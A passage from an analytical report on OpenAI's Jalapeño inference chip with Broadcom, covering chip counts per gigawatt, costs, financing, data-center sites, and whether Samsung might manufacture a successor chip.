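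| Both racks in use, plus 20% for the site | 1.51 kW | 66,000 | 0.66 million | 0.86 million | 6.6 million |

It isn't entirely clear which row the agreement refers to. Reuters referred to the chips' power consumption, which could mean the first or second row. A summary in The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* refers to 10 gigawatts of "data center capacity", which sounds more like the last row. Tan gave his gigawatt figures in June and September without defining them. This section uses the second row below because it is the most natural reading of an agreement to deploy racks of accelerators. Depending on the row, though, the contract for 1.3 gigawatts could mean anywhere from about 860,000 to 1.9 million chips.

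Actual power use could also be lower than the racks' stated draw. In the August tests, Jalapeño sustained at most 550 of its rated 700 watts. If that held in service, a pair of racks would draw about 142 kilowatts, and a gigawatt would power about 900,000 chips. An operator could install that many only if it was confident the chips would never all reach their full rated power at once.

The figure of 8 million chips for ten gigawatts assumes that every chip is a Jalapeño, but much of the later volume will be its successors. Tan said in June that power per chip keeps rising, so each gigawatt can run fewer chips, and each chip has a higher price. If a Gen 2 chip drew twice as much power as a Jalapeño, for example, a gigawatt would run only about 400,000 of them.

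At 161 kilowatts per pair of racks, 1.3 gigawatts comes to about 8,100 pairs. If half of them arrived in the last three months of 2027, OpenAI and its partners would have to install about 310 pairs a week. Five gigawatts in 2028 would require about 600 pairs a week all year, if the new racks drew the same power. At those rates, a delay of a few days per rack would leave thousands of chips waiting, which explains why OpenAI is already working on installation time.

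### What the chips cost

The Information reported that producing chips for all 10 gigawatts would cost up to $180 billion, or $18 billion per gigawatt, according to a May 2026 article in The Decoder. The first phase would cost about $18 billion. If that phase is the 1.3 gigawatts due in 2027, it would cost about $14 billion per gigawatt.

On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon got a lower figure by dividing Broadcom's forecast AI revenue by the gigawatts Tan had listed for its customers. Broadcom forecast $115 billion for fiscal 2027, against about 10 gigawatts, and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, against about 20, which works out to $11 to $12 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon said Broadcom's competitors had suggested something like $40 billion per gigawatt. Tan replied that custom chips cost less than half as much as GPUs and that Rasgon's comparison supported his point.

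The gap is probably smaller than that. Tan had just said that some of the 30 gigawatts might not go into production within the two years, because the data centers might not be ready. If only 24 gigawatts did, the same revenue would come to about $14 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom's executives also told analysts in June that it sells "only chips". Nvidia's figure may include racks and other equipment that OpenAI has to buy separately for Jalapeño, from Celestica and others.

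At 800,000 chips per gigawatt, the estimates of $11 billion to $18 billion imply about $14,000 to $23,000 per chip. These amounts include some of Broadcom's networking equipment, and Rasgon's figure is an average over several customers with different chips. The per-chip range is still the best available guide to the order of magnitude.

Cheaper chips reduce the total cost of a data center by a smaller percentage than they reduce the cost of its chips. Reuters (2025) quotes an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 to $60 billion, with Nvidia's products making up more than half. If the total is $55 billion and the chips account for $35 billion of it, replacing them with custom chips at $18 billion would cut the chip cost by almost half but the total by only about 30%, to $38 billion.

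### Who pays for them

OpenAI and Broadcom had not worked out how OpenAI would pay when they announced their agreement in October 2025, according to The Information's *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* (2026). OpenAI was growing fast but losing money at the time (Fortune, 2025), and it has to buy chips long before they generate any revenue.

Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips, an OpenAI executive told colleagues in a memo. According to passages from The Information's report in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*, Microsoft would install the chips in its own data centers and rent them back to OpenAI. A purchase commitment from such a creditworthy company would reassure Broadcom that it would get its money back. Forty percent of $18 billion is about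 $7 billion.

Microsoft had not agreed by then and could still refuse, and a refusal would have changed the financing terms. Sachin Katti, an OpenAI manager, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" in an internal message, according to The Decoder. Katti also wrote that the condition would apply only to the first chip. OpenAI was going ahead because it thought the chip was strategically worth the cost.

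In June Broadcom set up another source of money, a financing platform with the investment firm Apollo and the credit and insurance business of Blackstone, another large investor (Apollo, 2026). The platform is meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips and networking for AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. Tan's forecasts for those two companies add up to a similar amount, 22.3 gigawatts, with 6.3 for OpenAI and 16 for Anthropic (1 in 2026, 5 in 2027 and 10 in 2028). Broadcom evidently expects outside investors to fund most of what it sells to them.

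The first $35 billion in financing went to Anthropic, for a little over one gigawatt, and shows how much risk Broadcom may have to take on. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the financing had three parts and that Broadcom backed the two senior ones, of $6 billion and $24 billion, which are repaid first.

Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told investors in September that outside investors supply the money and that Broadcom may add "modest residual value guarantees" where necessary. Such a guarantee promises that used equipment will be worth a certain amount. For example, lenders might finance $10 billion of chips and count on selling them for $4 billion if the customer stops paying. If the chips sold for only $1 billion, a full guarantee would require Broadcom to pay the other $3 billion. On the same call, an analyst put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first Anthropic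 deal at about $29 billion, and Thuener confirmed that his figures still held. That is 83% of the amount raised, so "modest" seems a poor description of the largest possible loss, even if Broadcom is right that the loss is unlikely.

Jalapeño would make riskier collateral than Anthropic's chips, which are Google TPUs. Google uses huge numbers of TPUs itself and might take back used ones. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Jalapeño to anyone else, and programs it in its own language, mostly with its own tools. The chip can run open-weight models, which reduces the risk a little because another company could in principle use it to serve them. But if OpenAI stopped paying, it would probably also stop maintaining the software, and the lenders would own a million chips that few people know how to program. This may be partly why Broadcom wanted Microsoft, which has decades of data-center experience,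 to own some of them.

By October, Broadcom was working on a loan for OpenAI. According to 龙, Bloomberg's sources said early talks were for about $30 billion of debt to fund OpenAI's purchases of the custom chips. No formal process had started, and the plan could still change. On the same day, 第一财经's *博通计划为OpenAI定制芯片项目融资逾500亿美元* (2026) ("Broadcom plans to raise over $50 billion for OpenAI's custom chip project") put the figure at more than $50 billion and named Apollo and Blackstone among the lenders in talks.

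The two figures may describe different things, such as the debt alone and the whole financing package. Whether either is enough depends on the cost per gigawatt. At The Decoder's figure of $18 billion per gigawatt, the 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $23 billion, so $30 billion would cover them and leave some for 2028. Anthropic's deal raised up to $35 billion per gigawatt, perhaps because it covered more than the chips. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would need up to about $45 billion, which only the $50 billion would cover.

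OpenAI also competes with other companies for lenders' money. Broadcom was raising $60 billion for Anthropic at the time, and Oracle and SpaceX were seeking large sums for chips of their own. The talks over the first phase suggest that credit, as well as power, has constrained OpenAI's custom-chip program. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of power, not money, which may be true of its overall budget.

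Tan argued that investors had reason to keep lending because each gigawatt could bring an AI company $30 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, revenue would cover the price of the chips within about a year. But the figure doesn't subtract spending on electricity, rent, staff and research, and Tan has an interest in selling chips. His argument also assumes there will be enough demand for AI to use several new gigawatts every year.

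### Where the chips will go

Other companies' data centers will house at least some of the chips at first. In OpenAI's June announcement, Tan named Microsoft as a data-center partner. That suggests Microsoft had agreed to house some of the systems, but doesn't show that it had agreed to buy any. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is also working with neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware.

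A full network of 2,048 Jalapeño chips, with its hosts, draws about 2.6 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt deployment would hold about 39 such networks. Sites built for recent Nvidia systems can probably handle the racks, since Shan and colleagues compare the combined power draw of an accelerator rack and its host rack to that of a double-width version of Nvidia's GB300 rack.

Getting the sites finished in time is harder. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan told analysts Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it had forecast, but he worried about whether customers could deploy the chips on schedule. A customer needs land, a power supply and a building, which the industry calls a shell, before racks can go in. Tan said Broadcom had based its 2028 forecast on which customers' sites would be ready by then.

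Power is often the slowest of these. Some operators avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines or other generators on site, as xAI has done at its Colossus 2 data center. Jalapeño's efficiency is no help until the building is ready, and a delay reduces the chip's value more than the building's, because the chip soon faces newer competitors.

Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, raised another risk on the September call. AI companies depend on cloud providers for land, power and buildings, and some of those providers have ties to Nvidia. Arya asked how much say the AI companies have in which chips they use. Tan conceded that they rely on outside clouds in the short term but predicted that they would eventually run their own data centers, as Google does. That is plausible for the 2030s, but it doesn't fully answer the question for 2027, when OpenAI needs room for about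 8,000 pairs of racks. A provider that has already ordered Nvidia systems, or borrowed money based on them, may not want to give up the space for OpenAI's chips.

### The rest of OpenAI's computing capacity

Jalapeño is one of several sources of computing power for OpenAI. Richard Ho told Axios that the others include Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, a company that makes very large chips for fast inference. In the weeks before the Broadcom announcement in October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and a deal for 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, according to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ.

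| Source | Announced amount | Type of commitment | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, 2027 | 1.3 GW | Contract, according to Tan | None as of 8 October 2026 |
| Broadcom, 2028 | Over 5 GW | Tan's forecast | None |
| Broadcom, through 2029 | 10 GW, including the amounts above | Term sheet for the racks, as of October 2025 | None as of 8 October 2026 |
| AMD | 6 GW | Multi-year supply deal, October 2025 | First gigawatt due to start in 2026 |
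| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Plan announced in September 2025 | Nvidia GPUs already run OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |

If OpenAI and its suppliers built everything in the table, the total would be at least 26 gigawatts, and Broadcom's chips would make up 38% of it. The 1.3 gigawatts under contract are 5% of the total.

The AMD and Nvidia rows show the original announcements, and such plans change. TechInsights says the Nvidia partnership may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030, with Nvidia guaranteeing OpenAI's investments. Huang puts the cost of a complete one-gigawatt data center at $50 to $60 billion, so $600 billion would buy 10 to 12 gigawatts, close to the original plan. If the money is only for chips, at $35 billion per gigawatt, it would buy enough chips for about 17 gigawatts.

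OpenAI will keep buying from Nvidia mainly because Jalapeño isn't designed for training. OpenAI will need GPUs or similar hardware to train each new model, at least until it has its own training chip. It also said in August that it would keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely for inference.

OpenAI can't get enough Jalapeño chips in 2027 to meet its needs, and Ho told Axios that demand inside the company was too high for it to imagine selling any. Nvidia and AMD systems can fill the gap while Jalapeño's production grows, and they protect OpenAI if Jalapeño is late again. OpenAI also has a financial reason to install AMD's chips, because its right to buy AMD stock at a token price depends partly on how many it deploys.

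OpenAI also has to keep existing models available for a long time because, as TechInsights points out, business customers often choose a particular model and build their software around it. Moving such a model to Jalapeño would take new kernels and testing, and the savings might not justify the work if OpenAI will retire the model in a year. TechInsights expects OpenAI to leave these models where they are and put new or heavily used ones on Jalapeño. Services where users pay for speed, such as coding agents, seem a good place to start, because Jalapeño's benchmark lead over Nvidia's GPUs is largest there.

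## What OpenAI said about Samsung, and which chip it meant

Part of the volume that Broadcom forecasts for 2028 depends on Jalapeño's successor, which OpenAI has barely described. Harrison Kim may have been referring to that chip when he mentioned Samsung on 9 September 2026, but he didn't say which chip he meant. His words best fit Gen 2 and Gen 3, the two data-center chips planned after Jalapeño, and Gen 3 fits the other evidence better than Gen 2. But he may instead have meant a chip for phones and similar devices, or joint work on memory.

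### What OpenAI had disclosed about Gen 2 and Gen 3

Two weeks before Kim spoke, OpenAI wrote that Gen 2 was "deep in development" and Gen 3 was "taking shape". It added only that each generation would build on the last and improve efficiency and speed.

At Hot Chips, OpenAI's speakers said the Gen 2 chip is meant to deliver better performance per watt and the Gen 3 chip to make low-latency serving economical, according to ServeTheHome. They wanted the architecture to make better use of the combined bandwidth of all the memory stacks, not just add more bandwidth.

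Gen 2's aim suits a company short of power, and OpenAI could pursue it with a newer process node, a better circuit design or both. Gen 3's aim addresses a weakness Jalapeño shares with GPUs, which is that throughput falls steeply at the highest speeds. Jalapeño keeps about 5% of its peak throughput per kilowatt at those speeds. If Gen 3 kept 20% of Jalapeño's peak, the fastest answers would need a quarter of the power they need on Jalapeño.

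OpenAI did not give a name, foundry, process node or tape-out date for either chip, or say whether Broadcom would work on them. The speakers thanked Broadcom and Celestica at the end of the talk. Samsung's absence from the thanks means little, because ServeTheHome doesn't mention thanks to TSMC either, even though TSMC makes Jalapeño.

### What Kim said in Seoul

Kim was speaking at a press conference in a Gangnam hotel to mark the first anniversary of OpenAI's Korean office. According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, he called "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" one of the areas where OpenAI had "made the most progress and gained the most recognition" with Samsung Electronics. Reuters said he did not elaborate.

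Samsung said it could not confirm information related to customers. Contract chipmakers usually answer this way whether or not a report is true, so the reply is not evidence for or against the report.

Kim runs a national office, not the hardware team. He also had a commercial reason to speak well of Samsung, which he described at the same event as one of the largest ChatGPT deployments in the world. He is therefore a good source for the existence of a joint project but a weaker one for its details.

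The English wording is probably a translation. 안 (2026) reported Kim's answers more fully in Korean, in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"* ("Stargate Korea, being built with Samsung and SK: OpenAI says it is taking longer than expected"). When a reporter asked how the spread of AI would affect Korea's chip industry, Kim replied that demand for AI chips would continue and that better chips allow faster and deeper computation. He also said OpenAI was working hard to secure what its future infrastructure needs, which made cooperation with Korean companies in the chip supply chain very important. He didn't name a specific chip or factory in that answer.

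Reuters appears to report the same answer, but says Kim was talking about demand for memory chips. In the Korean text he refers to AI semiconductors, which can include processors. Reuters may have inferred that he meant memory because most of the chips Korea sells are memory, or Kim may have mentioned memory at another point.

Kim was more guarded about Stargate Korea, a plan to build AI infrastructure with the Samsung and SK groups. He said it was taking longer than expected because OpenAI's idea of a data center had changed since October 2025. He said he would have liked to announce more at the anniversary, but it was too early. Since he was this careful about an unfinished plan, he probably had something real in mind when he said the chip work had made progress.

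OpenAI has no chip factories, so in any joint production Samsung would do the manufacturing. But Kim's word "production" could mean anything from preparing a design for the factory to making chips in volume. Kim also named only the parent company, Samsung Electronics, which has three businesses that could be involved. One makes memory, System LSI designs chips, and Samsung Foundry manufactures chips designed by System LSI or other companies.

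### How the headlines went further

The same day, some outlets added details that OpenAI had not given. The headline *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026) presented a manufacturing deal as settled, although OpenAI had not defined the collaboration.

The Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*, is more careful, but the outlet inferred "could be made"; Kim did not say it. The article first reports that Kim revealed a plan to outsource some processors to Samsung Foundry, though he does not mention such a plan in the quoted sentence. The outlet then reasons that, if the information is accurate, OpenAI will buy accelerators from both TSMC and Samsung and must need enormous volumes. It later acknowledges that OpenAI did not explain whether the work concerned Jalapeño or another processor.

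The trade press also understood the remark to mean logic chips. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*, treated it as a sign of where Samsung's most advanced wafers are going. TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* kept closer to the quotation and noted that Kim had not explained Samsung's role.

All these articles depend on the same sentence from Kim. They are useful as informed guesses about what he meant, but they don't add evidence that Samsung has an order.

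### A second source for Jalapeño

Samsung might be preparing to make Jalapeño alongside TSMC. OpenAI would like more of the chips, and a second manufacturer would also protect it if TSMC had a production problem or gave its capacity to larger customers.

However, Kim's phrase "the next-generation chips we are developing" doesn't fit Jalapeño well, because OpenAI had already been testing that chip for months by September.

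The timing is also unattractive. The Samsung version would need its own physical design, tape-out and testing. If engineers started in September 2026, reached tape-out in six months and took another 13 months to put the chip into service, as planned for the original, the first Samsung-made Jalapeño would enter service around April 2028. Existing software might save a month or two. But Broadcom expects to be shipping Jalapeño's successor in 2028, so OpenAI would be paying for a second version of a chip it was about to replace.

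An earlier start would help only if OpenAI could also get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each Jalapeño needs six stacks of HBM4. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung had sold out its 2027 HBM supply by late October. Extra processor dies would be useless in 2027 unless OpenAI had already reserved memory for them.

OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have a second foundry make Jalapeño. It could still use two foundries by having TSMC make one generation and Samsung another, which would be a more natural way to get the double-sourcing that Tom's Hardware describes.

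### Gen 2 or Gen 3 at Samsung Foundry

Kim's phrase matches OpenAI's own account of its plans. In late August OpenAI had two later data-center chips in development, and two weeks later Kim used the plural and said "we are developing". He may have had production in mind for Gen 2 and research for Gen 3, but that reads a lot into a sentence that is probably a translation.

Samsung is also a more plausible choice than it once was. In July, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a report that Samsung had won a contract to make AI chips for Anthropic, and linked the deal to Samsung's 2-nanometer process. If that is right, one of OpenAI's closest competitors has already judged Samsung good enough. OpenAI also wants a choice of suppliers, and it currently has only one foundry for its accelerators.

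The main difficulty with Gen 2 is that OpenAI must have chosen its foundry well before Kim spoke. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's engineers developed Jalapeño in short cycles of writing RTL, measuring the resulting circuits, trying the physical design and revising the RTL. Area, timing and power all depend on the process node, so a team working this way needs to know the node early.

If Gen 2 follows Jalapeño's schedule, with nine months of RTL work and then 13 months from tape-out to service, it has to tape out around May 2027 to enter service in mid-2028. RTL work would have begun around August 2026, which is consistent with "deep in development". OpenAI would have settled on Samsung by the summer of 2026 at the latest.

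That would conflict with the Commercial Times story about Titan 2 and TSMC's A16 process. The story is weak evidence, but it is the most specific published claim about where the second chip will be made.

Broadcom's forecast for 2028 matters more. Hock Tan gave it only a week before Kim's remark, and he probably wouldn't have included Jalapeño's successor unless Broadcom expected to supply it. The forecast therefore makes it unlikely that OpenAI had moved Gen 2 to Samsung without Broadcom. Samsung could still be the manufacturer, since Broadcom has no advanced chip factories and could buy wafers from either foundry.

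Gen 3 raises fewer problems. A chip that is only "taking shape" may not have a final foundry, and no public forecast from Broadcom clearly depends on it. Early work with a foundry also fits the phrase "joint production and research" fairly well. A customer and a foundry often make test chips to measure how fast a circuit runs on a new process and how much power it uses. They can do this for a year or more before the customer orders anything.

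If that is what Kim meant, OpenAI could still decide to build Gen 3 at TSMC. Serious work with Samsung would be worthwhile even then, because it would strengthen OpenAI's negotiating position with TSMC and provide a fallback if TSMC ran short of capacity.

### A 2-nanometer chip for devices

Five days before the press conference, 李 reported on a different kind of chip in *三星与Arm联手杀入端侧AI！2nm定制芯片启动，OpenAI或成关键客户* ("Samsung and Arm team up on on-device AI: custom 2nm chip project starts, OpenAI may be key customer"). The article described a joint project of Samsung and Arm, the British company whose processor designs most phones use. The product is a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines the main parts of a computer on one piece of silicon. It would run AI models inside a phone or another device, which reduces the load on data centers, shortens delays and keeps more data private.

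The companies divide the work as follows:

- Arm supplies the architecture and RTL of the AI accelerator, passes on the customer's requirements and coordinates the project.
- Samsung's System LSI business designs the complete SoC.
- Samsung Foundry plans to manufacture it on a 2-nanometer process.

Arm approved the initial one-time development costs in late August. Its license lets Samsung use the technology only for this customer's product, and Samsung would sell the finished chips directly to the customer. Industry sources named OpenAI as the candidate customer. According to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Teams Up with Arm to Develop 2nm On-Device AI Chip*, none of the three companies had confirmed this.

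The timing suggests that Kim may have meant this project, since reporters had been writing about it for less than a week when Kim spoke. The project would also involve Samsung in both design and production. 李 also calls the product a next-generation on-device chip, but "next-generation" is weak evidence because chip companies use the term for almost everything.

The division of labor doesn't fit Kim's sentence as well. Kim spoke of chips that "we are developing", but OpenAI would be the customer for a chip that Arm and Samsung were developing. OpenAI might not even deal with Samsung's engineers often, because Arm passes on the customer's requirements. The project had also only just started, so Kim would have had little reason to count it among the areas of "most progress" unless the companies had done a lot of work before Arm approved the budget.

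Kim used the plural, so he may have meant other chips as well as the device chip. But if he meant only the device chip, his remark isn't evidence about Jalapeño's successors. A device chip shares a few watts with a screen and a radio, so it can't replace a 700-watt data-center accelerator.

### Memory for OpenAI's chips

Memory is the best-documented part of the relationship. In October 2025 Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Jie puts the projected demand at 900,000 wafers per month of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that HBM stacks also contain. That figure was a production target, not a binding order. Samsung is also the probable supplier of Jalapeño's HBM4, according to Shan and colleagues.

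OpenAI has good reason to keep good relations with its memory suppliers. Jie cites a TrendForce forecast that the average selling price of HBM will rise 121% in 2027, partly because more of the supply will be HBM4, which is expensive. SK hynix has contracted to sell, or is negotiating to sell, essentially all the HBM it will produce through 2029, and its head of HBM sales said that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply.

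But OpenAI's own chips would use very little of the memory in the Stargate target. The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 come to about a million Jalapeño chips, each with six memory stacks. If each stack contains 12 layers of DRAM, the chips need about 74 million memory dies. Assuming, for illustration, 300 good dies per wafer, that is about 250,000 wafers, or roughly eight days of production at the target rate of 900,000 a month. Most of the memory would have to go to other companies' accelerators and to ordinary servers, so "the next-generation chips we are developing" would have been a strange way for Kim to describe this supply deal.

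Korean coverage also tended to treat the two subjects separately. The day after the press conference, *오픈AI 'AI칩 브레인' 삼성 온다…30일 삼성 AI포럼 기조연설* ("OpenAI's 'AI chip brain' is coming to Samsung to give the keynote at its AI Forum on the 30th"; 서, 2026) listed joint research and production of AI chips as one area of cooperation and memory supply as another.

A narrower version of the memory explanation is more convincing. Samsung could be developing a custom base die for Gen 2 or Gen 3 while TSMC makes the processor. A base die is the logic chip under each HBM stack that connects the memory to the processor, and memory makers have begun to customize base dies for large customers. A country manager might well describe Samsung's work on such a die as joint production and research on OpenAI's next chips. A custom base die would also suit the goal of using more of the memory's bandwidth in Gen 3.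 None of the companies has described such a project.

While HBM is scarce, Samsung might also give better treatment on memory to a customer that offers it a foundry order. This would explain why OpenAI might want Samsung as a manufacturer even if TSMC had the better process, though it is speculation about OpenAI's motives.

### What Broadcom and TSMC could lose

Broadcom is OpenAI's design partner and TSMC is its foundry. If OpenAI changed foundries but kept Broadcom, TSMC would lose business but Broadcom might not.

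| What Kim may have meant | Effect on Broadcom | Effect on TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung also makes Jalapeño | Probably sells more chips, after redoing the physical design | Is no longer the only manufacturer |
| Samsung makes Gen 2 | Probably stays, since Tan's 2028 forecast includes the successor | Loses part of the volume planned for 2028 |
| Samsung makes Gen 3 | Uncertain, because neither company has named a design partner | Loses later orders, probably from 2029 at the earliest |
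| Samsung and Arm supply a device chip | Loses nothing it has now | Loses nothing it has now |
| Samsung supplies memory or base dies | Keeps its role | Still makes and packages the processor |

Broadcom would lose the most if Samsung took over the design work as well as the manufacturing. Samsung can offer both, as it is reportedly doing in the Arm project. If Gen 2 makes up half of the 5 gigawatts in Tan's forecast for 2028, it would be worth about $28 billion to $45 billion to Broadcom, at the earlier estimates of $11 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt. That is 12% to 20% of the AI revenue Broadcom expects that year. As chief executive of a listed company, Tan would be taking a serious risk by forecasting that volume if he knew that OpenAI was moving the chip elsewhere.

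The only known contract covers 2027, so OpenAI could probably take a later chip such as Gen 3 to another design partner without breaking any commitment the companies have made public.

### What has emerged since September

TechSpot reported that Samsung refused to confirm the work, but carried no comment from Broadcom or TSMC. Broadcom's financing talks in October give no sign of a break with OpenAI. Broadcom would have been less likely to help finance OpenAI if it had expected to lose it as a customer after one generation, although the loan could be for Jalapeño alone.

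Contacts between OpenAI and Samsung continued. 서 reported that Richard Ho was due to give the keynote at Samsung's AI Forum on 30 September. Ho is responsible for the data-center chips, so the invitation fits an interest in Gen 2 or Gen 3 somewhat better than one in a device chip. But he had presented Jalapeño a month earlier, which also made him an obvious choice for any audience of chip engineers.

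A month later, Sam Altman visited Korea for two days and brought Ho along, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* ("OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets Samsung and SK to strengthen cooperation on AI and chips"; 박, 2026). In a photograph OpenAI released, Altman hands a keyboard to Song Yong-ho, head of the AI center in Samsung's chip division.

Samsung, however, described the meeting as a seminar for about 50 executives from its technology, finance and biotechnology companies, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). The topics were how AI might change the companies' decisions and operations, and what new business it might bring. Song's job also fits using AI inside the chip division better than it fits selling foundry services.

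Ho's presence suggests that the trip was about more than the management seminar, which had little need for a chip designer. Altman also had lunch with SK's chairman and SK hynix executives. 박 says the content of that meeting was not known, but presumes it covered HBM supply and data centers. Ho would have been useful there too, so the trip fits talks on memory about as well as talks on a foundry order.

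In early November, Jie still described OpenAI's custom accelerators as chips it was developing with Broadcom, and attributed Samsung's leverage over OpenAI to scarce memory. That emphasis would be surprising if Ho had announced a foundry order at Samsung's forum five weeks earlier. As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Samsung appears to have said publicly which chip Kim meant.

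## What making the next chip at Samsung would require

If Samsung makes one of OpenAI's data-center processors, OpenAI can keep the architecture and most of the RTL, but engineers will have to redo almost every later step. That work takes months, and OpenAI would then have to compete for production at a foundry that expects more orders than it can fill in 2027.

### What carries over and what doesn't

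The RTL can in principle go to any foundry, because it doesn't describe individual transistors. OpenAI's simulator, serving software and most of its tests also carry over.

The chip's layout doesn't carry over to Samsung, because it follows one foundry's design rules. For every layer of the chip, these rules specify how narrow a wire may be, how close it may run to its neighbor and which shapes the factory can print. The transistors differ too. On TSMC's N3P process, which Jalapeño uses, the gate covers three sides of a thin fin, while on Samsung's 2-nanometer process it surrounds the channel completely.

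Engineers usually build a chip's logic from a cell library, a set of ready-made gates with known size, delay and power on one manufacturing process. Samsung's process would need a different library, which would change the timing of every path through the chip, and a large chip has millions of paths. At Jalapeño's planned 1.80 GHz, a signal has 0.56 nanoseconds to get from one storage element to the next. If a path takes 0.54 nanoseconds with TSMC's cells and 0.58 with Samsung's, engineers have to rearrange the logic or slow the clock.

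The caches use ready-made memory blocks, which are also specific to a process. Their size matters because Jalapeño's main die is already an estimated 840 square millimeters, and lithography machines can expose at most 858. If the same design came out 5% larger at Samsung, the architects would have to remove cores or cache. A 2-nanometer process should be denser than a 3-nanometer one, but these names no longer refer to actual measurements and aren't directly comparable between foundries.

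The circuits for high-speed links are harder to move than ordinary logic. They are largely analog, so they depend on the exact electrical behavior of the transistors, and engineers usually verify them on a test chip first. Jalapeño's network links sit on the separate I/O chiplet, so OpenAI could keep buying that chiplet from TSMC and move only the compute die. The compute die would still need new circuits to connect to its memory and to the chiplet.

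Packaging also ties the design to TSMC. Shan and colleagues say that the November 2025 tape-out covered the whole CoWoS design, not just the main die. Samsung has its own method, I-Cube, for placing processors and memory side by side, but the wiring under the dies would differ, as would the way the package spreads heat and bends as it warms. Someone would also have to take responsibility for a package that combined Samsung's die with TSMC's chiplet.

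Samsung would then have to make new photomasks (the stencils for each layer) and engineering samples, and the chip would have to pass qualification again because approval of TSMC's version wouldn't count for Samsung's. Electrek (2026) lists the same steps for a Tesla chip. OpenAI would probably also have to retune its kernels, since their prefetching depends on the chip's exact delays, though its AI tools could do much of that work.

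### One chip at two foundries, or one chip for each

Tesla has tried making the same chip at two foundries. In April 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Tesla had taped out AI5, its next self-driving chip, to both Samsung and TSMC. The foundries will make slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

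In July a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the Samsung version of Tesla's AI5 had reached tape-out, then deleted the post after news reports. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) places this tape-out several months after TSMC's. That timing is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that both versions had taped out by April. Musk may have meant that Tesla had handed over its design, since Nam says Samsung had been adapting it to its own process in the meantime. Musk also showed a prototype whose marking suggests it was made in Korea in late March, so Samsung may have built an earlier version.

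OpenAI probably can't plan on a gap as short as Tesla's, which is about three months. Tesla chose both foundries early enough to prepare for them together. Its AI5 chip also uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops, so it doesn't need HBM or the packaging that goes with it.

Tesla plans to give each foundry its own design for later chips. Wccftech's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reports that Samsung will make AI6 on its 2-nanometer process in Texas, and TSMC will make an improved version, AI6.5, on its own 2-nanometer process in Arizona. Tesla therefore fits each chip to only one process, but if Samsung falls behind on AI6, TSMC can't simply make more of it.

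OpenAI would follow this second pattern if TSMC made Gen 2 and Samsung made Gen 3. It would avoid paying for the same physical design twice and would still learn how to work with another foundry. But it would have no quick replacement if either chip had problems.

### Yield on a very large die

According to Nam, the market assumes that Samsung's 2-nanometer yield is above 60%, and he took the news about AI5 as support for that assumption. In late October, Samsung told investors that it was still working to stabilize the yield, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* ("Samsung: utilization at 8 nanometers and below will exceed 100% next year; Taylor fab to start up").

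A yield figure is hard to interpret without the size of the die. If the 60% refers to a phone processor of 120 square millimeters, a die of 840 square millimeters covers seven times the area and works only if all seven phone-sized patches are free of defects. The chance of that is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%. If the 60% refers to a die half the size of Jalapeño's, the yield for a die of Jalapeño's size would be 0.6 squared, or 36%.

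These figures are too pessimistic for a chip like Jalapeño, because it can work with some cores and memory channels switched off. But at the defect rate implied by the phone example, a die of Jalapeño's size would have 3.6 defects on average. Even if every die could tolerate two defects, only about 31% would work.

The relevant yield for OpenAI is therefore Samsung's yield on very large dies, for which there is no public figure. OpenAI could reduce the problem by splitting the next chip into two smaller compute dies. Each would be more likely to work, but the links between them would use area and power and add some of the delay that Jalapeño's architects tried to remove.

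### Customers, the Texas plant and a shortage of capacity

Samsung's best-known 2-nanometer customer is Tesla, whose $16.5 billion agreement covers its AI6 chip. Anthropic may be another, if July reports are right. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometer projects in 2026 as in 2025. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung foundry to double 2nm design wins in 2026 on Broadcom talks* that Samsung told investors in July it was discussing several projects with Broadcom.

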